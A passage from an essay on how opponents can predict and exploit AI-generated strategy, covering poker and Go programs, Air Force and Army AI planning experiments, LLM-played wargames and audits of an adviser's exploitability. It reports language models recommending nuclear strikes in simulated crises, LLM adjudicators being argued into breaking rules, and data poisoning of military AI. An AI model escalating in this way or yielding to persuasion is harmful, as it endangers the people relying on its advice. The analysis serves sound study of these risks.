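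Leaving prepared moves can also hurt the player who does it. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* describes a 1995 game in which a prototype of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ran out of prepared moves, made a crucial mistake and lost to the program Fritz 3.

### When AI made players safer

Regret minimization makes poker programs hard to exploit because it reduces what a well-informed opponent can gain. A human player gets the same protection only by following the program's probabilities for each action closely enough. The Go program KataGo became extremely strong without comparable protection. Because anyone could run it, attackers could search for positions that its training had missed. Correcting those mistakes helped most against attackers who could not retrain against the corrected version.

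The danger of predictable advice also depends on the game. A penalty kick is much less effective if the goalkeeper knows where it is going, and a poker bet is less effective if it reveals the player's cards. A sound move in Go or chess remains sound when the opponent expects it, although the opponent may find the best reply more easily. AI advice therefore makes a player safer when it replaces mistakes with moves that work even against a prepared opponent. It creates a new risk when the recommended move depends on surprise or leads to a position that the player doesn't understand and the opponent has already studied.

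## AI advice in military planning and wargames

Military plans often depend on surprise, so an enemy who can predict them gains more than a Go player who expects a sound move. A planning staff usually develops a few alternative ways to carry out a mission, called courses of action, plays each one out against what the enemy might do, and recommends one to the commander. Armed forces are trying out AI to propose courses of action, play the enemy and judge who wins. Published tests show that AI makes planning much faster, but they contain almost no evidence on whether it makes plans easier to predict.

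### Speed and quality in the Air Force's tests

The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) compare AI tools with military staff on simulated battle problems. In the second experiment, in 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. The tools were about as accurate as people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that a tool needed 10 seconds to produce a course of action and a person needed 16 minutes, which makes the tool about 96 times as fast. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the figure at about 400 times. Some of the tools' plans would not have worked, such as one that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

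*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute. Of those from the best tool, 97% were viable and tactically valid. Military staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action met the same standard.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes an uneven contest. The organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. People forgot or misremembered parts of the 20-page briefing. The company behind the 97% tool had reworked all the briefing's spreadsheets and texts so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operations, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force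 team's planning framework.

The scores also don't measure whether the enemy expects the plan. A plan can be viable and tactically valid and still be the first one the enemy prepares for. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a later Air Force experiment too, but speed protects a plan only if the enemy has to see the plan before responding. An enemy who has predicted it can prepare before the staff starts work.

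### More options to choose from

A staff with more good options can be harder to predict. Gallitelli (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that a commander and staff can usually evaluate two or three courses of action, while an AI system can generate dozens. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force experiments, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and supporting aircraft. Henley reports that Ohlund said exploring many courses of action and executing only some keeps options open.

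Generating more plans with AI makes a staff harder to predict only if the staff sometimes chooses a plan other than the one with the highest score. If it always chooses the highest-scoring plan, an enemy with a similar tool can predict the choice from three hundred plans as easily as from three.

Suppose an AI tool's top plan succeeds 70% of the time against an enemy who has not prepared for it and 40% against one who has. A set of ten good plans from the tool succeeds 67% of the time on average against an unprepared enemy. If the staff draws one of the ten at random and the enemy can prepare for only one, the success rate is 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 40 = 64.3%. Always using the top plan is better only if the enemy has less than a 19% chance of having prepared for it.

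The ten plans have to differ enough to require different responses from the enemy. If all ten attack along the same road, the enemy can defeat them all by blocking it. The staff should also use a randomizer to choose the plan, because Foster found in laboratory games that language models asked to choose at random tend to pick the most likely option.

None of the Air Force accounts reports how much the generated plans differed, or whether staff chose less predictably after seeing more of them. The argument for extra options is therefore sound but has not been directly tested.

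### Testing a plan against simulated responses

AI can also generate enemy responses, so a staff can look for weaknesses in a plan before using it. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark for this in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, with 50 invented scenarios ranging from air defense to humanitarian evacuation. They kept one side's plan (Blue) fixed and let the other side (Red) choose the best of several randomly generated plans.

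| Plans Red could choose from | Blue's advantage score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.479 |

In a simplified battle calculation, Blue won 46 of 50 scenarios (92%) when Red had only one plan, but 41 (82%) when Red could choose from eight. A plan that looks good against one response can therefore look worse against an opponent who considers more options.

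But this Red does not exploit Blue. The benchmark gives each plan a quality score based on its own effectiveness, cost and risk, and calculates Blue's advantage as

(Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2)/4.

Red's best plan is the same whatever Blue does, so learning Blue's plan would gain Red nothing. In the patrol game, by contrast, an attacker who learned where the guard was could double the defender's average loss. The benchmark measures the effect of the opponent getting better, not the effect of the opponent learning the planner's plan.

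Vidra and colleagues also had five specialized planning programs propose plans for Blue, let simulated Red teams attack each plan, and revised the two best in response. The system chose a revised plan 76% of the time. The revisions improved the plans' scores but did not make the plans clearly harder to counter. The pressure from Red's strongest response fell by only 0.002 on the benchmark's scale, which was not distinguishable from zero. None of the planners in these tests was a language model, so a more capable system might do better.

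The researchers also found that, because of a software error, a setting meant to change how the program framed a scenario had no effect on the plans. A test of how sensitive the plans were to framing had therefore shown no change, and a staff that saw only this result could have wrongly concluded that the plan was robust.

### Doctrine, scores and rules that an enemy can learn

Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, examines COA-GPT, an experimental planning system from the US Army Research Laboratory. The system prompts a language model with the mission, the available information and military doctrine. The model proposes a course of action and revises it after comments from the staff. The system then tests the plan in a simulated battle.

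Gallitelli lists avoiding predictable results among the problems that earlier research left open. The article argues from history and military theory and does not test how predictable COA-GPT is, but its points about doctrine give reason for concern. Gallitelli counts the doctrine in the prompt as an advantage because it makes the quality of plans depend less on who is on duty. Gallitelli also treats studying an adversary's doctrine as a standard way to predict the adversary's actions. If a system follows doctrine more consistently than a tired or inexperienced staff would, an enemy who has read the doctrine should be able to predict its plans better.

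Human staffs follow doctrine too, so this argument doesn't show that COA-GPT is more predictable than they are. Doctrine may also allow several good plans for the same mission. To settle the question, someone would have to give opponents the doctrine and compare how well they predict plans made with and without COA-GPT.

An enemy could also exploit the way COA-GPT scores plans. The system awards 10 points for destroying an enemy force or seizing key terrain, subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats, and counts the casualties on each side. Gallitelli compares this to the American use of body counts in Vietnam, which units inflated to please their superiors and which did not measure the enemy's determination. If a staff ranked plans by points alone, an enemy who knew the scoring could expose two unimportant units, together worth 20 points, to draw an attack away from a key position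 worth 10.

COA-GPT also gives each unit a single order at the start and can't change it during the simulated battle. Gallitelli suggests preparing rules in advance. For example, an armored unit that loses more than 30% of its strength in the first ten minutes would retreat to a named position and call in artillery. This would make the plan more flexible, but an enemy who learned the rule could concentrate fire on the unit early and wait for it at that position. Varying the threshold and the destination would make the rule harder to exploit.

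An enemy may also tamper with the data used to train a system (data poisoning). Gallitelli cites research by the Swedish Defence Research Agency on this danger and recommends permanent teams that attack the army's own AI systems to find weaknesses. An enemy without access to the data can still influence it by placing decoys or acting out false habits. The theory of deceptive followers shows that this can benefit the enemy, but none of the military tests described here examined whether it does.

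### What staffs did with the advice

A human staff could remove a model's habits from a plan by rejecting or changing its advice. Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether this happens (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, *AI Command and Staff*). Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In the first exercise, students prepared a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack and did not bring up Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the gap and remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news. AI advice might help a staff discover such habits, but Donovan, the AI model used in the exercise, did not bring up Taiwan either.

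Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with one model is too little evidence for that conclusion, and Taiwan is a poor example because it is central to published writing on conflict between China and the United States. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model used only the material it was given. A staff can partly guard against this by asking what the scenario leaves out.

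In the second exercise, a team planning for the Pacific asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organizers allowed it. The recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem only after thirty minutes, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring would let an opponent who can guess the model's first answer predict roughly where the staff will end up, even if officers revise the plan by hand. But there was no comparison team without AI, and such a team might have become just as attached to its own first idea. The students in the first exercise also ended with a policy far less aggressive than the one Donovan initially recommended, so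 they did not simply follow its advice. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

American, Canadian and British personnel took part in the third Air Force experiment. If their countries adopted the same planning tool, an enemy could use what it learned from one country against all three. These tests did not measure how similar the tool's advice to each country would be.

### When a model plays the enemy

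NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame at George Mason University in which fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, ChatGPT had to consider Russia's strategic priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before choosing each response.

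An AI opponent is more demanding than a fixed script because it reacts to what players do. Players can also face it many times because it takes few resources to run. Cohen (2026) is skeptical in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that models lack the grudges, preferences and forgetfulness that shape human decisions. Cohen adds that, outside experiments, professional wargames have very rarely used language models as independent players.

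If a staff also gets its plans from a language model, the greater danger is that the adviser and the simulated enemy have the same blind spots. Suppose a plan has a weakness that the simulated enemy attacks in 1% of games. After 100 games, there is a 63% chance that the staff has seen the attack. If the simulated enemy never attacks it, even 10,000 games will not reveal the weakness. The model that failed to mention Taiwan when advising might also overlook it when playing China. Using human players or a different model for the enemy reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text may still share some assumptions.

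Some evidence suggests that language models misread opponents. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test based on a wargame, elite, professional and ordinary human players all did better than language models at identifying an opponent's traits and predicting their strategy. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.8 at recognizing an opponent's attitude to risk but only 42.2 at predicting strategy. The researchers suspect that models assume opponents are patient and consistent. A staff that tested its plans against a patient, consistent opponent would be poorly prepared for one who takes large risks.

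Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. It found that they predicted their opponents' actions and reasoned about their opponents' reasoning without being told to. This shows that the models can consider an opponent who thinks ahead, but not that they can predict a real government's actions accurately.

### What changes a model's choices

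An opponent who wants to predict or steer a model needs to know what its choices depend on. In Payne's simulated crises, deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended scenarios but "vulnerable to deadline-driven nuclear gambles." If an AI adviser behaved this way in practice, an opponent could try to influence its advice by creating or removing a deadline.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players avoided war, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players initially set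 their own goals, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

League and Dawson suggest that the objective drives escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it instead to training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. If the training text is responsible, an enemy could expect a similar tendency from many models without knowing anything about the staff. If the objective matters more, the enemy would need to find out or guess the objective the staff gave its model. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the explanations.

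Even the language of the prompt may affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The researchers varied only the language of the prompt, and the paper's full title recommends asking in Japanese. Such sensitivity makes the advice less reliable, but it can also make the advice harder to copy. An enemy who asks the same model in another language, or with a different objective, may get a different answer from the one the staff received.

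### Models as judges

The US Army War College has also used language models to judge outcomes. Its earlier classroom wargames had strict rules and laborious judging, and they produced mixed results. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars instead tried a simpler tabletop-style exercise and used language models to speed up the judging (War Room, 2026). Faster judging allows more games, but a judge that shares the adviser's assumptions may approve the adviser's plans only because they fit those assumptions.

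Players may also learn to persuade the judge instead of beating the opponent. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests for this in a role-playing game by giving models persuasive arguments for breaking the rules. In military wargames, the right answer is also often unknown to the judge. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A plan that repeatedly wins in simulation may therefore be well suited only to the simulation.

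### An experiment that would measure exploitation

None of these tests compared an opponent who knew how the planner used AI with one who did not.

| Test | Who made the choices | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Third Air Force experiment (Henley) | AI tools and military staff | None described |
| Vidra and colleagues | Simple planning programs | Chose its own best-scoring plan, whatever the planner did |
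| Wilcox and Metcalf | Officers and students with an AI adviser | None described |
| NSI | NATO officers | ChatGPT, which responded each turn |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Language models | Language models that predicted each other's actions |
| League and Dawson | AI players | AI players that responded during the game |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Language models | Fictional country with the same history in every language |

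Gallitelli proposes live exercises in which both sides use AI for planning. The opponents would adapt, but if both sides always have AI, the exercises can't measure how it affected either side's performance. A better experiment would assign staffs at random to plan without AI, to follow an AI adviser's top recommendation, or to draw at random from several good plans it suggests. All opposing teams would know the scenario, and half would also receive the staff's earlier plans and, where the staff used AI, a copy of the adviser. All opposing teams would have the same time to prepare, and the judges would not know which staffs had used AI.

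The results might look like this, with invented success rates for the staffs:

| How the staff plans | Opponent knows only the scenario | Opponent knows the staff's method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Follows the AI's top recommendation | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Draws from several AI plans | 62% | 57% | 5 points |

In this example, following the top recommendation makes the staff more exploitable, since an informed opponent takes away 20 points instead of 8. The staff still does slightly better than it would without AI because its plans start out much stronger. A commander needs both comparisons. A study that tested only uninformed opponents would lead to the wrong recommendation for how to use the tool.

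If researchers recorded only success or failure, the experiment would need about 500 games for each of the four combinations, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a loss of 20 points from a loss of 8. No war college can play that many games with human staffs. Researchers could reduce the number by scoring results on a finer scale and having several opposing teams respond to each plan. They could also use AI teams for most of the games and human teams to check whether the same plans fail against people.

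## Testing a plan for exploitability and watching for adaptation

Few planners can run thousands of war games before a decision, but most can check a plan by taking the opponent's side:

1. List what the opponent can observe or copy, such as past choices, public statements, the AI adviser and its prompts, the source of random numbers, and the people who know the plan.
2. Find his best response, assuming he uses everything on the list.
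3. Compare the planner's result against that response with the maximin value.
4. Repeat the check whenever the plan or the adviser changes, and watch for signs that the opponent has adapted.

In the invented penalty game, the cautious kicker shoots left 20% of the time because the adviser predicts that the keeper will favor the left. The maximin value is 79.1%.

| What the keeper knows | Keeper's response | Scoring rate |
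|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the forecast is right | Dives left 60% of the time | 80.4% |
| The kicker's odds | Always dives right | 75.0% |
| The draw | Dives to the side of the shot | 68.0% |

If the keeper can read the run-up, the last row applies, and always shooting right (70%) is better.

### Finding the best response

In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, as in Li and Huang's check on poker strategies. Software released with *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) now does this in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five larger games, each with millions of situations in which a player may have to choose.

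Results against ordinary opponents are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a simple learning program to play Leduc hold'em. A near-equilibrium program won 0.72 per game against it, but the best response, the strategy that wins the most against that program, would have won about 2.39. The learning program was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random.

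The choice of test opponents can reverse a ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares ways to train a program to play a card game. One method did best against four outside players (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models) but was among the weakest against the other trained programs.

### When a trained opponent finds nothing

In a large game, the planner can hold its strategy fixed and train a program to beat it, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in small games and trains a new exploiter for large ones. As in Go, the exploiter's result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

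A successful attack is strong evidence that a plan is exploitable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which an exploiter eventually learned to beat all of the highest-rated programs from several training methods.

An unsuccessful attack proves much less than a successful one, because even a capable attacker can miss much of a weakness. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter found only 69% of the true exploitability of a player who always calls, while a simpler search designed for poker found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the exploiter found 99% and the simpler search 65%. A planner using either attacker alone would have missed about a third of one player's exploitability.

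Their chess test failed more completely. The exploiter learned to beat an early version of a chess program but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. The program was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from.

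Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, report that a pool of exploiters gained no advantage over their language-model agents in Kuhn poker. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the exploiters in the pool. Kuhn poker uses just three cards, so an exact calculation from the agents' choice frequencies could show whether any exploiter would gain an advantage. In larger games, a planner should try several kinds of attacker, including people, and record how much effort went into each attack.

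### Auditing an adviser

A language model's strategy is not written down anywhere, so the planner has to estimate it from the model's answers. Foster's test of exploitability works as a general procedure:

1. Describe the decision in several ways that do not change the problem. Foster used twelve versions.
2. Ask each version many times, in a new conversation each time.
3. Randomly divide the answers to each version into two halves.
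4. Use one half to choose the opponent's best reply.
5. Calculate what that reply earns against the other half.

The auditor needs the second half because even a perfectly random adviser will seem to have habits in a small sample. Suppose an adviser in matching pennies chooses heads half the time, and the auditor asks ten times. A reply chosen to beat the more common answer will win, on average, about 62% of the time against those ten answers, but only 50% of the time against new ones.

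The planner should run the test for each wording separately and then for all the wordings combined. Combining them can hide a habit, such as always recommending the first option listed, so the combined result is the right measure only against an opponent who does not know which wording the planner used.

The result also depends on how many answers the opponent has. Using only five answers per prompt, Foster found no clear gain against Claude Haiku when Haiku had a randomizer. However, the data could not rule out a gain of up to 14% for an opponent who knew Haiku's exact odds for every prompt. The auditor should therefore collect at least as many answers as the opponent could.

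### A Coup adviser with published thresholds

*CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes an adviser that is unusually easy to copy. In the card game Coup, each player has two hidden role cards but may claim to have any role. A player who claims to have a Duke, for example, may take three coins. Anyone may challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card.

CoupVisor estimates the chance that a claim is true and recommends a challenge if the estimate is below a threshold, usually 25%. It always gives the same advice in the same situation. Huynh chose a fixed rule because users can inspect it, but acknowledges that, in theory, any such rule is "exploitable in the limit".

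An opponent can work out the advice sooner than that, before he lies, because the paper prints the formula and thresholds and the inputs are all public. If a player in a four-player game claims a Duke on the first turn, the formula gives about a 37% chance that the claim is true, and CoupVisor advises against a challenge. It then counts the unchallenged claim as evidence that he has a Duke. If nothing else changes, the estimate rises to 51% for his second claim and 56% for his third, above any threshold the rule can set for such a claim. A player who lies about the Duke every turn therefore becomes safer with each lie, unless the user overrules the advice.

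In Huynh's 500 simulated games, a policy of never challenging made the better choice 82% of the time, compared with 57% for CoupVisor, because the scripted opponents mostly told the truth. But an opponent who knew that nobody would challenge him could lie all game. The simulations could not reveal this weakness because their opponents did not adapt.

The tests used earlier settings, under which CoupVisor made the opposite mistake. Among 2,670 challenged claims, it recommended challenging 942 that were true and missed only 96 that were false. An opponent could exploit that tendency too, by making true claims that look false.

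Huynh suggests randomizing the advice, with odds based on the adviser's uncertainty about the cards. This would make individual challenges harder to predict. But the right odds also depend on what each side gains or loses from a challenge.

### How quickly a habit shows

Suppose an opponent wants to know whether a planner chooses one action with probability *q* or follows an even mix. Each time he sees that action, the evidence for the habit is multiplied by *q*/0.5. Each time he sees the other, it is multiplied by (1 − *q*)/0.5. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so if the habit is real, the average gain in evidence per observation is

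*D* = *q* ln(2*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln(2(1 − *q*)).

He reaches 20-to-1 evidence when the total passes ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 3.0/*D* observations.

| How often the planner chooses the action | Average evidence per observation (*D*) | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.495 | about 6 |
| 75% | 0.131 | about 23 |
| 60% | 0.020 | about 150 |
| 55% | 0.005 | about 600 |

The true averages are slightly higher because the last observation usually carries the total past the target. An opponent who doesn't know which habit to look for needs more evidence. If he checks 100 possible habits and therefore demands 2,000-to-1 evidence, he needs only about two and a half times as many observations. If the habit belongs to a language model, he can collect those observations from the model before he meets the planner.

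If a player halves a habit's distance from the equilibrium mix, the opponent needs about four times as many plays to detect it, but the gain per play typically only halves. A small departure can therefore gain more in total before the opponent notices. In the penalty game, the keeper should compare the kicker's record with the equilibrium mix, which sends 64% of shots to the right. If the kicker always shoots right, the keeper has 20-to-1 evidence of the habit after seven kicks, and the kicker has gained 0.20 goals on average by then. If the kicker shoots left 20% of the time, the keeper needs about 47 kicks for the same evidence, and the kicker gains about 0.62 goals.

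This assumes that the forecast holds until the keeper has that much evidence, and that the kicker then returns to the equilibrium mix. The slower plan is better only if the kicker has at least 16 kicks to take. In a single shootout, the kicker would gain more from the stronger habit if the keeper has not prepared for it.

### Noticing that the opponent has changed

The planner can use the same calculation to watch the opponent. Suppose the keeper dives left 60% of the time, so the kicker always shoots right. The kicker wants to know whether the keeper has begun to dive left only 20% of the time. Each dive to the right doubles the evidence for the change (0.8/0.4), and each dive to the left cuts it to a third (0.2/0.6). If the keeper now dives right every time, the evidence passes 20 to 1 after five dives. If the keeper has not changed, the chance that the evidence ever gets that high is at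 most 5%.

Goals are a much slower signal. The kicker's scoring rate would fall from 82% to 70%, and a planner who watches only results would need about 70 kicks on average to tell the two rates apart.

If the keeper changes later, the evidence will already have fallen far below 1 to 1 and will have to climb back. The usual remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls lower. This catches late changes faster but will eventually cause a false alarm, so the planner should also require evidence stronger than 20 to 1.

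*AWESOME*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, addresses a similar problem. Its program compares how often the opponent takes each action in consecutive blocks of rounds. With blocks of constant length and a fixed threshold, chance alone would eventually cause a false alarm. The program therefore uses longer blocks and a stricter threshold over time, changing both at rates that leave some chance of never raising a false alarm.

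After an alarm, the program returns to an equilibrium strategy and discards everything it has learned, which its designers admit may be wasteful. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes an alternative, BPR+, which keeps its old models in case the opponent returns to an earlier strategy.

Methods for detecting an opponent's strategy need time to adjust when it changes. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that detection became less accurate when the opponent changed strategy quickly, since he might change again before the program had adjusted. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that several existing methods assume he will keep the same strategy for several rounds. If he doesn't, the planner has no stable habit to exploit and should use its safe strategy.

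### Signs of being led on

A habit that an opponent plants deliberately is harder to recognize than an ordinary change in strategy. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), one detection method worked well against an opponent that switched between fixed strategies but failed when the opponent switched to a strategy that modeled the learner.

The planner should be suspicious of a habit if the opponent loses little by it, especially if he shows it when the stakes are low and drops it soon after the planner starts to act on it. These signs don't prove deception, because an honest opponent also adapts. But the planner can follow the gift rule and risk no more than the opponent has already given away.

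If the opponent guesses correctly much more often than chance predicts, that suggests he knows the result of the random draw. When the kicker follows the equilibrium mix and the keeper independently dives left 45% of the time, the keeper should guess correctly on about 51% of kicks. If he guesses correctly on 80% of a long series, he can probably see or predict where each shot will go. The kicker then has to hide the draw better or use the best fixed action.

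### A fallback rule

Before using a plan, a planner should decide what will make it return to the safe strategy, because bad results are easy to explain away after a run of success. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a rule into a program. The program first tests the opponent and chooses a strategy. If its recent average payoff then falls below the maximin value by more than a set margin, it plays the maximin strategy for a fixed number of rounds before trying again.

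In a tournament covering many kinds of game, with 200,000 rounds per match, the program earned the highest average payoff against every type of opponent except itself. But its theoretical guarantee requires long games, and halving the shortfall the planner will tolerate multiplies the number of rounds needed by eight.

A planner with only a few dozen occasions needs a quicker trigger. The kicker could return to the equilibrium mix when the evidence of a change reaches 50 to 1, or after a total expected loss of half a goal, whichever comes first. An opponent who learns this rule can set it off on purpose, but then the kicker loses only the chance of further gains. The opponent can also try to keep the evidence just below 50 to 1, which is why the rule needs the limit on total losses.

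### Adapting to one exploiter and exposing a weakness to another

Correcting a weakness can create a new one. Shen and How (2022) studied this in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* with two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Two programs controlled different joints of each robot. One earned points when the robot moved forward, and the other when it moved backward.

They first trained an exploiter to beat the forward program, then froze the exploiter and let the forward program adapt to it. Meanwhile, a second exploiter, which started as a copy of the first, kept learning against the forward program as it changed. In the table, an adaptation score of 1 means doing as well against the first exploiter as a program trained directly against that exploiter. A robustness score of 1 means doing as well against the second exploiter as a program trained against a varied group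 of opponents.

| How the forward program adapted | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly against the first exploiter | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained against a model of the first exploiter | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| The same, but with the model kept close to the varied group | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
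| Trained only against the varied group | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Adapting to a model of the first exploiter left the program more vulnerable to the second. Keeping the model close to the varied group gave up some of the adaptation but prevented most or all of the damage. These scores probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because Shen and How chose its settings using results against both exploiters. Still, a planner who has fixed a weakness should test the new plan against a new attacker, as in the later KataGo tests.

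### What the precautions cost

CoupVisor can show its user the estimate and the threshold behind each recommendation. A planner who randomizes can explain the odds, but if today's plan differs from yesterday's, the only explanation is chance. That may be hard to defend after a failure, so the planner should get the odds approved before drawing a plan.

Training an attacker can take a lot of computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialized AI chips for a day in their large games. In Leduc hold'em, their method took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, so there is no reason to train an attacker for a game that a computer can solve exactly. A successful audit also produces a working attack on the planner's own strategy, which the planner has to keep as secret as the draw.

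Secrecy makes a plan harder to coordinate, because the people who carry it out have to know it. In the patrol example, randomizing the guard's position is worthwhile only if the attacker has less than a 25% chance of learning the draw. Suppose each person who knows the draw has an independent 3% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then 24% with nine people and 26% with ten. A defender who has to tell ten people should therefore leave the guard at the first target, since that plan needs no secrecy.
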